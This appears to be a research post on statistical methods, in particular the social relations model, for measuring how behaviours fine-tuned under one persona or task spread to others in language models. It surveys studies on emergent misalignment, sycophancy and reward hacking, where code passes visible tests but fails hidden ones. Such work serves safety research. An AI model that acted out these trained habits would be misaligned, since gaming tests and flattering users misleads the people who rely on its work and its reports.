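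A control model, trained the same way on harmless data, is a better comparison for separating the behaviour from the general effects of fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) use matched controls of this kind in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. But a control also has run noise. If the whole persona grid shares one control, any quirks that control shows under particular personas shift the corresponding columns. If each source has its own control, each row also includes noise from a second training run.

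Test prompts can favour particular recipients too. A question about caves may elicit mentions of goblins mainly under a fantasy persona, and if every cell uses that question, scores rise throughout the fantasy persona's column. Suppose these persona-specific reactions have a variance of 0.20 for a single prompt. Averaging over ten prompts leaves 0.02 in the apparent recipient variance, and averaging over 100 leaves 0.002. Sampling a hundred answers to each of the same ten prompts still leaves 0.02.

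Models' reactions to prompts are partly systematic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was uneven across evaluation questions, and that the models' internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning could predict the detailed scores afterwards. This variation isn't noise if a claim covers only ten particular questions, but it is noise for a claim about questions in general, which is almost always what people want to make.

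A word search is enough to count goblin mentions, but for flattery or unsafe advice researchers usually ask another language model to judge each answer. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list the choice of judge, the small set of questions and the score thresholds among the factors that affect measured misalignment rates. A judge that misreads one persona's style distorts the results in that persona's column. Subtracting the baseline removes a constant bias but not a proportional one. If a judge misses 30% of the unsafe advice given in pirate dialect, a real rise from 0% to 40% is measured as a rise from 0% to 28%.

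Ratings also depend on what the judge can see. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate identical answers with and without the discussion that preceded them. Seeing the discussion raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. The system prompt could have a similar influence in a persona grid, so it seems safest to hide it from the judge. The judge would still see each persona's style, though, and a second judge could make the same errors as the first. Guerra and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for each judge. It showed no sign of a problem, even though judges without an answer key gave high ratings to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% for judges with one. It would therefore be worth checking the judge against some hand-labelled answers from every persona.

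Judging can also leave cells of the grid empty. Mukherjee and colleagues have their judge mark incoherent or repetitive answers as degenerate, and they drop an evaluation when at least a quarter of its answers are degenerate. This rule is sensible for their purposes, but in a grid it could remove most of a row when training has damaged the model, or most of a column when a persona speaks oddly. The cells would then not be missing at random.

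### Noise in single cells looks like a pairwise effect

Each cell also has sampling error from its limited number of answers. A rate of 30% from 100 answers has a standard error of 4.6 points, or a variance of 21. If the pairwise effects in a grid of such cells have an apparent variance of 36, more than half of that is sampling error. The binomial formula gives the sampling variance without any repetition, but it assumes independent answers, and several answers to one question are often similar.

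Runs can differ in where a habit appears as well as in how strong it is. One run under Nerdy might produce goblins mainly under playful personas, and the next might spread them more evenly across personas. With only one run, we can't distinguish this variation from a special link between Nerdy and the playful personas. Collecting more answers from the same run measures its pattern more precisely, but only another run can show whether the pattern recurs.

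Both kinds of noise bias the estimate of mutual transfer towards zero. The cells for Nerdy to Default and Default to Nerdy come from different runs, so their noise adds to the pairwise variance but not, on average, to the covariance. If half the apparent pairwise variance is noise, a true mutual transfer of 0.6 would be estimated as 0.3.

Subtracting row and column averages from a grid of scores removes any error that is constant along a row or column, without extra runs, but it leaves the noise in single cells. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, do this for grids of 30 colours, cities, animals or trees that a model can come to prefer. *Steering Geometry* (2026) does the same when it pushes a model towards one human value and measures the effect on others, treating strong sources and easy targets as confounds. Zhao and Zhong used one seed per trait, so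 a high score in one of their grids could be a real link or a peculiarity of one run.

### The extended model

The social relations model needs a few more terms to represent these kinds of noise. Let r number the training runs under persona i, and q the test prompts:

score(i, r, j, q) = mean + source(i) + run(i, r) + recipient(j) + pairwise(i, j) + run × recipient(i, r, j) + prompt(q) + prompt × recipient(q, j) + error(i, r, j, q)

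Statisticians say that runs are nested in sources, because Nerdy's second run has nothing in common with Default's second run. Prompts are crossed with recipients, because every persona answers every prompt. (A fuller version would add a prompt × source term, for questions that happen to suit what the model learns under one persona.) If a researcher averages R runs and Q prompts in each cell, the variances that the ordinary calculation estimates are:

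apparent source variance = source variance + run variance / R

apparent recipient variance = recipient variance + prompt × recipient variance / Q + baseline error variance

apparent pairwise variance = pairwise variance + run × recipient variance / R + error variance / (R × Q)

A judge's quirks also add to the recipient variance, and averaging over several judges shrinks them in the same way. Each kind of noise needs its own repetition:

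| Kind of noise | What it looks like | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Source effect | Several training runs per persona |
| Run × recipient | Pairwise effect | Several runs per persona, each tested under every persona |
| Prompt × recipient | Recipient effect | Several prompts, with separate scores for each |
| Baseline error | Recipient effect | A second batch of answers from the untrained model |
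| Judge × recipient | Recipient effect | A second judge for the same answers |
| Sampling error | Pairwise effect | Several answers to the same prompt in the same cell |

Kenny describes a simpler approach, which is to measure everything twice and count as stable whatever correlates between the two measurements. For personas, this means building two complete grids. The covariance between the source effects in the first grid and those in the second estimates the stable source variance, and the same works for recipients and pairs. This needs no list of noise sources, but any error the two grids share will look like a lasting property of the personas. The second grid therefore needs new baseline answers, new prompts and a new judge.

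Existing models in psychology and statistics have parts of this structure. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) adds test items to the social relations model. For a yes-or-no item, the log-odds of a yes are the sum of the actor, partner and pairwise effects minus the item's difficulty. In speed-dating data, the model could separate pairwise variance from error without the couples meeting again, because each person answered several questions about each partner. Test prompts could play the same part in a persona grid, separating pairwise effects from sampling error. Because every prompt in a cell goes to the same trained model, they would not separate pairwise effects from run noise, which has no equivalent in speed dating.

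The model in *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks* is closer to the nested part. It includes actor, partner and pairwise effects for both individuals and their households, and allows for differences between the people who report a tie. Runs are nested within personas much as individuals are within households, and judges resemble reporters. Unlike individuals, runs exist only on the source side, because a persona can be used as a test without being trained.

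### An experiment with repeated runs

Tang and colleagues have some of the data needed to fit this model. They fine-tune a "teacher" model to prefer an animal, have it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" on those numbers. Teachers and students start from 13 snapshots of one model, saved at different points in its pre-training, which gives a 13-by-13 grid of teacher-student pairs.

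Noise affects this grid somewhat differently from a persona grid. Each cell here needs its own student run, so luck in training a student affects one cell and largely averages out along the row. Only luck in training the teacher affects the whole row. A persona grid has no separate students, so a single run fills each row. With 20 personas, that takes 20 runs instead of 380, but each row is more exposed to chance.

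In a smaller experiment on transfer between two sizes of the Pythia model, Tang and colleagues repeated both steps, training three teachers with different seeds and three students from each teacher, or nine students per setting. With this design, the spread among students of the same teacher estimates the student noise. The spread between the three teachers' averages reflects teacher noise plus a third of the student noise, so subtraction separates the two. A persona grid needs the same treatment on its source side: two or more runs under each persona, each tested under every other persona, with separate scores for each run and prompt. (How to divide a fixed budget between runs and personas is a later question.)

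### Which scale should the scores use?

Even a perfectly measured pairwise effect can depend on the units. A behaviour's odds are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose one source has no effect on any recipient, while another raises every recipient's log-odds by 1. In log-odds, there are no pairwise effects, because each source affects every recipient equally. But the second source takes a recipient that starts at 4.7% to 11.9%, and one that starts at 50% to 73.1%. These are rises of 7.2 and 23.1 percentage points, so in percentage points the source seems to have an extra effect on the recipient that starts at 50%.

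A pairwise effect can also appear in log-odds but not in percentage points. If a source raises one recipient from 5% to 15% and another from 50% to 60%, both rise by 10 percentage points, but the rises in log-odds are 1.2 and 0.4.

Tang and colleagues' grids show that this is a practical problem. Multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor, with an adjustment for how close together the two snapshots were, explained about 95–98% of the variation across thirteen grids. Transfer that follows a pure product has pairwise effects on the raw scale but none on a log scale, because logarithms turn products into sums. If two teachers have factors of 1 and 2 and two students have factors of 10 and 20, the four scores are 10, 20, 20 and 40, and an additive model leaves a remainder of +2.5 or −2.5 in every cell.

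Mukherjee and colleagues use the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% would become infinite, so for k answers out of n that show the behaviour, Mukherjee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted rate:

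probit score = Φ⁻¹[(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution. The adjustment keeps every cell in the analysis, but it makes the score for a cell with no goblins depend on how many answers the researcher collected. No goblins in 20 answers gives −1.98, none in 100 gives −2.58 and none in 1,000 gives −3.29. Among cells at zero, those with fewer answers will therefore appear to have picked up more of the behaviour. A single answer also changes the score much more when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Going from 0 to 1 in 100 raises the score by 0.41, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.025. If most rates in the grid are near zero, much of the apparent pairwise variance on the probit scale could come from one or two stray answers.

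A model that works directly with the counts, as Gin and colleagues' does, doesn't need the adjustment. In such a model, zero out of 20 is weak evidence of a low rate, and zero out of 1,000 is strong evidence. But no scale or model can recover differences that the test didn't register. If a persona never mentions goblins whatever the source, its column shows only that its susceptibility is below some level. A ceiling also hides differences. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, it accepted 100% of them both with no system prompt and with a malicious one. Choosing test prompts that produce middling rates, or shortening the training, is better.

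Zhao and Zhong avoid zeros by recording the probability the model assigns to an answer, rather than counting answers. Their score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. The score can detect changes too small to appear in any sample, but it gives those changes a lot of weight. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand scores the same as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty. An answer that is already likely also can't gain much. In one of their experiments, "blue" had on average 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours before training, and an answer that starts at 88.5% can gain at most 0.12. "Red" gained 10.89, relative to a control, in a student of a teacher that preferred vermilion. On this scale, a model's existing favourite will nearly always look like a poor recipient.

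For a grid with a wide range of rates, log-odds or probits seem the better default, with percentage points reported alongside because those are what users experience. Researchers should choose the scale before looking at the pairwise effects. Some pairwise effects remain whichever scale is used. For example, if Nerdy spreads goblins to Default more than Professional does, but spreads them to a third persona less than Professional does, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make the pattern additive. Baseline error can't produce such a reversal, because it shifts both sources equally within a column, but run noise and sampling error can.

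### What to do with the diagonal

A model can spread a habit only if it has learned it. Suppose training under persona A produces goblins in 80% of answers under A and 40% under other personas, while training under B produces them in 20% of answers under B and 10% under other personas. A is four times as strong a source in percentage points, but dividing the rate under other personas by the rate under the trained persona gives both sources a score of 0.5.

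Zhao and colleagues instead measure narrowness as the diagonal cell minus the average of the row's other cells, which is 40 for A and 10 for B. B's lower value makes it appear to spread the habit more broadly, but mostly reflects weak learning. Zhao and colleagues note that a low value indicates broad spread only when the behaviour remains strong under both the training prompt and the others.

Dividing a row by its diagonal rate spreads the error in that rate to every cell in the row. If A's diagonal rate is 80% and B's is 20%, each measured from 100 answers, both have a standard error of 4 points. That is 5% of A's rate but 20% of B's, so B's whole row could easily come out 20% too high or too low. On a log scale, division subtracts the same amount from each cell in the row, so all of this error goes into the source effect. When the diagonal rate is close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless.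 One of Zhao and colleagues' methods for preventing reward hacking cut it to 0.2% under the training prompt and 0.0% under the other prompts, and a ratio of zero there wouldn't show that the habit was confined to one persona.

Dividing by the diagonal can also create a false source–recipient covariance, because persona A's diagonal cell and the rest of A's column use the same baseline. If that baseline is too low, the whole column is too high. Dividing by the inflated diagonal cell then makes A look like a weaker source, while the other inflated cells make A look like a more receptive recipient. The distortion is small when the diagonal is large, but it always lowers the covariance.

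One reason to adjust at least partly for the diagonal is that it comes from the same run as the rest of the row. When a run happens to learn the habit unusually well, the diagonal and the other cells tend to rise together, so adjusting for the diagonal removes part of the run noise. Collecting more test answers for the diagonal cells reduces the main drawback of adjusting and requires no extra training.

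A researcher can also adjust by regression instead of full division. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on the probit scale, a behaviour's rate outside its training domain changes linearly with its rate within the domain. If the same holds for personas, the researcher can regress the source effects on the diagonal scores and study what is left. Noise in the diagonal makes the estimated slope too shallow, so this tends to adjust too little. Another option is to train under each persona until the diagonal reaches a set level, such as 70%, and then measure it again with fresh answers, because a run that stopped on a lucky measurement has not really reached that level.

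A developer who plans to use the same training recipe under every persona needs the unadjusted source effects, because weak learning is then one reason a habit doesn't spread. The adjusted effects show whether a habit that the model learns equally well under two personas spreads equally far from both. If Nerdy is a strong source before the adjustment and an average one after it, the model probably learns habits unusually well under Nerdy, and training it less under that persona may be enough to limit the spread.

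## What do published transfer grids show?

No published study appears to split a persona transfer grid into source, recipient and pairwise effects. The two closest, one on favourite colours and cities and the other on human values, subtract row and column averages to examine what remains. Several other studies contain all or part of a grid, and each provides evidence on at least one of the three effects. The evidence is best for source effects, because studies usually train under many personas and then summarise each row.

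### Which personas are strong sources?

The largest set of persona grids comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used 15 training prompts, four behaviours and two base models. Most of the prompts briefly assign a role, such as a counsellor, a merchant, an angel or an amnesiac, but one is "You are a helpful assistant." and another is a string of random text. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems (sycophancy), writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (reward hacking), and reasoning more briefly.

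Zhao and colleagues sum up each row by its narrowness, the diagonal cell minus the average of the others, leaving out any test prompt that asks for the behaviour outright. In a complete grid, the formula for row averages turns this into:

narrowness(i) = diagonal(i) − mean − source(i) + recipient(i) / (n − 1)

In the toy grid, Default's narrowness is 70 − 20 − 0 + 5/2 = 52.5. The last term is the average of the other personas' recipient effects with its sign reversed. It hardly matters in a grid of 15, because the formula then divides by 14 instead of 2. The diagonal matters much more, and it rises whenever the model learns the habit well. If the test prompts differ from the training prompts, the last term becomes minus the average recipient effect of the prompts tested, and the row's pairwise effects no longer cancel.

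A side experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the diagonal can contribute. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice under four system messages, then measured the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training message | Under that message | Under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number string | 57.1 | 48.8 | 8.2 |
| A random code | 60.7 | 49.3 | 11.4 |
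| A future date | 60.8 | 40.3 | 20.5 |
| A homunculus persona | 67.0 | 27.7 | 39.3 |

The homunculus scores 31 points higher than the number string. About 21 of those points come from lower rates under other prompts, which a weaker source would produce. The other 10 come from a higher diagonal.

The paper's main finding is that habits trained under prompts more distant from the default persona were narrower. To measure distance, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt before any fine-tuning, averaged its internal activity at the end of the input, and compared the direction of that average with the default's. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B (permutation p < 0.0001 for both). Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, possibly because a few very distant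 prompts strengthen the ordinary correlation.

I think personas close to the default are probably strong sources, as the correlation suggests. But the correlation is with narrowness, and it would also be positive if models learned habits more firmly under odd prompts. Correlating distance separately with the diagonal and with the rest of the row would settle this without any new training. The algebra above doesn't apply to brief reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues use a percentage reduction in length for it instead of a difference.

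One of the 15 prompts is close to the opening of ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt. Unlike OpenAI's goblin habit, the one trained under this prompt stayed mostly confined to it, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. Across three training prompts in the same experiments, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger model and measured relative growth, which can make a rise from almost nothing to 0.4% look large. The Nerdy-like persona was also much less narrow for sycophancy (26.0) and reward hacking (18.5) than for goblins. These are raw rates, so the untrained model's own sycophancy may account for some of that gap, but a persona's strength as a source could well depend on the behaviour.

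### Moving a persona closer to the default

Zhao and colleagues also changed how close prompts were to the default, because a correlation across prompts can't show that closeness causes spread. In one experiment they trained a behaviour with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt. Goblin narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8.

Most of that fall has little to do with the second persona as a source. After the first stage alone, goblins already appeared in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second stage raised this to 68.0%, a gain of 21.6 points, and raised the rate under its own training prompt from 40.2% to 72.8%, a gain of 32.6 points. The difference between these gains gives a narrowness of 11, still far below 63.5. The cases with two different behaviours avoid this problem, and they showed a smaller effect, with goblin training in the first stage cutting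 the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4.

In a cleaner experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model, under the Nerdy-like "playful mentor" prompt, to continue ordinary web text as it would under another persona. This stage taught no target behaviour. They then trained the habits as before.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
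|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The last row is a control in which neither persona was the mentor. It should have changed nothing, but sycophancy narrowness fell by 9 points and reward-hacking narrowness rose by 7.5, which roughly indicates how far chance or extra training can move these scores. Imitating the default beats the control by at least 11 points on every behaviour, so the effect looks real. Imitating the amnesiac beats it by only 3 points on sycophancy. The order within a column doesn't always follow distance from the default. The competitor is farther from the default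 than the amnesiac or the angel but gives lower goblin narrowness than either.

Narrowness alone can't show whether the mentor became a stronger source or the model learned the habits less well under it.

The default persona has a less special role in another grid, from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The study fits a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's preferences from its internal activity, under one persona and applies it under another, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas. With the tested persona's own preferences held constant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the source persona's preferences and at only 0.29 with the default Assistant's. With both personas' preferences held constant, the default ranked in the middle, below a mathematician. So the probes mainly carried over a trace of the source persona. The grid involves no fine-tuning,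 however, and preferences could spread differently from habits.

### Tasks as sources

Sources can differ much more when the rows are tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on 4,100 harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations, then tested each model on all 12. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

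The percentages below are averages over whole rows of the grid, with the three training domains pooled.

| Model | Trained on tutoring | Trained on advice | Trained on critique | Trained on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 62.7 | 52.3 | 46.7 | 24.2 |

Domains hardly differed, with OLMo averaging 45.5% for sport, 46.1% for medicine and 47.9% for finance. Every row covers the same 12 test cells, so recipient effects cancel. The diagonal is one cell in 12, so it can move an average by at most about 8 points. Most of the gap between tutoring and summarisation must therefore be a difference between sources. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the gap, even with a single seed, because each average combines three separately trained models and the order is the same in both base models.

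Summarisation may be a weak source mainly because harmful summaries are hard to learn. In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues trained student copies of Qwen3-14B to match the output probabilities of misaligned teachers. A student whose teacher had learned harmful sports summarisation misbehaved on only 24.5% of sports summaries. A student whose teacher had learned harmful medical tutoring misbehaved on 25.8% of them, although its teacher had not been trained on summaries.

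Askin and colleagues also report a source-side pattern in an artificial language, where they controlled everything the model had learned. Across six tasks, the better the model had mastered a task before misalignment training, the further misalignment in that task spread to other domains. The pattern was weaker but remained when they divided the spread by the misalignment in the trained cell. Six tasks are very few. If the same holds for personas, though, the ones a model plays most competently would be the strongest sources.

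### What makes a recipient take up a behaviour?

There is less evidence about recipients, and much of it concerns test prompts. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate 240 prompts by how much room each leaves for a coherent harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment, for example, leaves a lot of room, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little. The rating model saw only the prompts, but prompts it rated higher tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

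That is a recipient-side effect, because it depends on the test, not the training. It probably explains part of the difference between columns in the task grid. The student of the medical-tutoring teacher misbehaved on 74.8% of medical advice prompts, more than on medical tutoring itself (65.2%) and about three times as often as on sports summaries.

Every persona in a persona grid answers the same prompts, so the amount of room a prompt leaves for harmful answers raises or lowers all columns together. This produces a recipient effect only if the persona changes how much room there is. For example, a persona that answers in five words has few chances to mention a goblin, so it would look resistant whatever the source.

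Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that recipients are connected. While training Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant.", they penalised any change in its answers under the default prompt. The penalty cut the goblin rate under the other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. For reward hacking, the rate under the other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The default was one of more than a dozen test prompts, so most of the other personas had no penalty of their own.

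In a grid, this intervention looks like a weaker source, because almost every value in the row falls. But it works by keeping one recipient, the default persona, unchanged during training, and under an additive model there is no reason to expect that to protect the others. If the result holds for larger models, developers may not need a separate safeguard for each susceptible persona, because protecting the default might prevent most of the spread.

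### Links between particular pairs

The main result in Askin and colleagues' grid is that misalignment was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training, even in a different domain. Sharing only a domain made much less difference. This pattern means a shared task raises the pairwise effect, because if there were only recipient effects, the same test task would produce the most misalignment in every row.

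Advice and tutoring also transferred strongly to each other. Askin and colleagues suggest that in both tasks the answer can tell the user directly what to do. But these are also the two strongest sources, and medical advice, at least, is a ready recipient, so the cells between them would be high even without any special link. One would have to subtract the source and recipient effects to find out. (The published grids are heat maps, so this needs the underlying numbers.)

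Askin and colleagues had more control in the artificial language, where they set the similarity between tasks by design. The trained task depends on a set of 32 symbols, and three other tasks share 28, 24 and 16 of them. They graded the similarity between domains in the same way. Transfer rose with both kinds of similarity, but more with task similarity. These results come from a single trained cell, which is one row of a grid, so in principle a recipient could show high transfer either because it resembles the trained cell or because it readily picks up behaviours from any source. But the tasks all use the same kind of rule, which makes large differences in general readiness less likely.

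Repairing the models gave a much flatter grid. When Askin and colleagues retrained each misaligned model on good answers from one cell, misalignment fell to nearly zero for most combinations, whether or not the task matched. So links between tasks may depend on what the model is learning, or the floor at zero may hide them.

#### Characters and the personas that resemble them

The clearest evidence of a pairwise effect between personas is in *Story Imprinting*, which fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with helpful characters and half with a contrasting type. When someone told a character not to do something, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn, and each version had two training runs.

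After training, the Assistant took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the contrasting character was polite but sought help instead of giving it, the gap was smaller, with 30% for the helpful characters' habit and 20% for the other. The Assistant's results alone could mean that helpful characters are stronger sources for every recipient, but that cannot explain why the order reversed when a system prompt made the same models play a dismissive persona. Changing the scale on which the rates are measured cannot remove this reversal.

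The two habits compete within one model, so a rise in one may push the other down. They also come from the same training run, unlike two rows of an ordinary grid, which is an advantage because a run that happens to learn all habits well raises both.

Not every persona followed its matching character this closely. The dismissive prompt also reversed the order in models trained on helpful and sarcastic characters. Prompts for a saboteur and for a peer mostly suppressed the helpful characters' habit without making the other one common. There is also weak evidence of a source effect. When the researchers trained a base model (one without post-training) and prompted it to play Fred, an irritable and unhelpful character, Fred picked up more from dismissive and sarcastic characters than from helpful ones. But he picked up more from helpful characters than from peers or help-seekers, even though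 he doesn't obviously resemble the helpful characters more.

In another experiment, *Story Imprinting* varied how closely the tested persona resembled one of two types of character. One type was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply in French, while the other was an ordinary helper. System prompts gave the tested persona one, two or all three of these features. Adding features generally moved it towards the distinctive character's habit, which was the more common one once the persona had two features. With all three, the ordinary helper's habit almost disappeared. Across four training runs, the results were similar whether sarcasm or French was added first. Because the sources stayed the same while the recipient changed, a general difference between the sources can't explain the shift.

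*Story Imprinting* also reports that characters with mugs or diplomas from elite universities passed on their habit in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for characters from other universities. The paper concludes that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. This conclusion treats the gap as a pairwise effect, but the comparison has only one recipient. Elite characters might be strong sources for any persona, perhaps because the model gives more weight to prestigious people. A fair test would repeat the comparison with a persona that clearly belongs to a less prestigious university. If that persona also adopted the elite characters' habit more often, the gap would be weak evidence that the model represents the Assistant as similar to them.

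The paper's comparison of sarcastic, dismissive and saboteur characters has the same limit. The dismissive characters generally passed on less to the Assistant than the other two types, but with one recipient and one run per setting, we can't tell whether they are weak sources in general or just a poor match for the Assistant.

### Links that change with the strength of training

The straight-line relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found on the probit scale has a separate line for each pair of advice domains:

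probit(rate in test domain) = α + β × probit(rate in training domain)

Each point on the graph is one fine-tuned model, and each pair's points come from five base models and a wide range of training settings. Mukherjee and colleagues show 14 of these pooled fits in their main results, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy. In every fit, the line accounts for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). So a pair's line seems to depend partly on the two domains, not only on the model.

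Predicting a new model is harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four base models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. An R² of zero means the line predicts no better than the new model's own average would, and 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below zero.

In percentage points, however, the two behaviours were about equally predictable, with a median error of 10.1 points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. R² compares the error with the variation in the rates being predicted, so it can be very low when those rates barely vary. The lowest R², −6.81, came from OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the error was 14.3 points. An error of 10 points is small enough to tell wide spread from none, but too large to certify that a model gives unsafe advice less than 1% of the time.

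The slope β shows how fast a behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and it differs between pairs and sometimes between models. For spread from extreme sports to medicine, β was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of the models but only 0.16 in OLMo. Suppose the unsafe rate on medical questions starts at 20%, and further training raises the rate on sports questions from 50% to 84%. A slope of 0.16 would raise the medical rate to 25%, while slopes of 0.39 and 0.66 would raise it to about 33% and 43%.

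If slopes are specific to pairs of personas too, then pairwise effects depend on how strongly the model is trained. For example, two sources and two recipients could have four lines with the same intercept, with a slope of 0.8 from source A to recipient X and 0.5 for the other three pairs. When the behaviour's rate is 50% under both training personas, its probit is 0, so all four cells are equal and there is no pairwise effect. At 84% the cell from A to X is 0.3 higher than the others, and at 16% it is 0.3 lower, so the pairwise effect changes sign even though the personas are the same.

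Apparent links between particular personas can arise even when the slope depends only on the recipient. If the model learns the behaviour more firmly under some personas, a recipient with a steep slope will gain most from those sources, and this will appear as pairwise effects in an additive model. Training until every diagonal cell reaches the same level prevents this.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a few layers of the model, the rate of sycophancy in the test domain was roughly equal to the rate in the training domain. If the two rates were equal for every pair of domains, each cell would equal the diagonal cell in its row. Recipients would not differ, there would be no pairwise effects, and a source's strength would depend only on how well the model had learned from it.

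For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of domains. Among matched models that gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions in the training domain, the median difference in other domains was 28 percentage points. Training only the last three layers lowered spread to every recipient tested, so it acts mostly on the source side. A source effect therefore depends on both the persona and the training method.

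Mukherjee and colleagues' data include only two training domains per behaviour, too few to fully separate source, recipient and pairwise effects. The source variance would be estimated from a single difference, and only one pair of domains has transfer measured in both directions.

### Splitting a published grid

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives two complete transfer grids, along with the baselines. The rows are categories of visual puzzles, not personas, but the calculation is the same. Meng and colleagues trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning on one category at a time, then tested it on held-out puzzles from all six categories. This table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

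| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | (0.9) | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Cognition | 2.2 | (16.7) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | 4.6 | (6.6) | −0.3 | 5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | 0.1 | 8.7 | 2.8 | (0.1) | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Logic | 2.3 | 11.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | (9.0) | 3.0 |
| Puzzles | 1.9 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 9.9 | (6.9) |
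| Score before training | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |

Meng and colleagues did not split the grid. Applying the corrected formulas to the 30 off-diagonal cells gives a mean of 3.8 and these effects:

| | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source effect | 1.3 | 0.7 | −3.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Recipient effect | −2.4 | 6.0 | −2.4 | −3.3 | 4.2 | −2.1 |

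Meng and colleagues rank sources by "transfer breadth", the sum of all the gains in a row. Cognition comes first with 33.1, but half of that comes from its own diagonal cell. Without the diagonal, its row average ranks fifth of six, and the corrected formulas raise it to second. Apart from Geometry, though, the sources are so close that their order means little.

The correction makes a bigger difference in the other grid, which has four games. Training on FrozenLake, a navigation game, raised scores on the other three by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 12.1 to 18.5 for the other sources. FrozenLake's average is low largely because it excludes the FrozenLake score itself, which rose by 26 to 45 points after training on any other game. FrozenLake's corrected source effect is −0.3, almost exactly average.

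Separating the effects also changes what needs explaining. Training on Geometry lowered the Algorithmic score by 1.1 points. Geometry is a weak source in general and Algorithmic is a poor recipient, so the model predicts a slightly larger drop of 1.8 points even without any special conflict between the two. The drop therefore doesn't need the explanation Meng and colleagues suggest, which is that geometry puzzles teach a habit of reading off the answer that fails on problems needing step-by-step simulation.

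Meng and colleagues also note that Logic helps Cognition (11.0) more than Cognition helps Logic (5.8), and infer that some skills are prerequisites for others. About 1.8 points of the 5.2-point difference arise because Cognition tends to gain more than Logic, whatever the source. The other 3.4 points are pairwise, but they could be noise because each cell has only one score.

The variances depend heavily on the scale. The table compares percentage points with log-odds, treating the scores as success rates.

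| Variance | In points | Share | In log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.62 | 8% | 0.041 | 38% |
| Recipient | 15.40 | 73% | −0.004 | 0% |
| Pairwise, with noise | 4.12 | 19% | 0.068 | 62% |

Recipients account for nearly three-quarters of the variance when transfer is measured in points, but none of it when transfer is measured in log-odds. The two recipients that looked most receptive in points, Cognition and Logic, started above 30, while the other four started below 8. The same change in log-odds produces many more points from the higher starting scores, which is enough to create the whole difference between recipients. A persona that already mentions goblins fairly often could look highly susceptible for the same reason.

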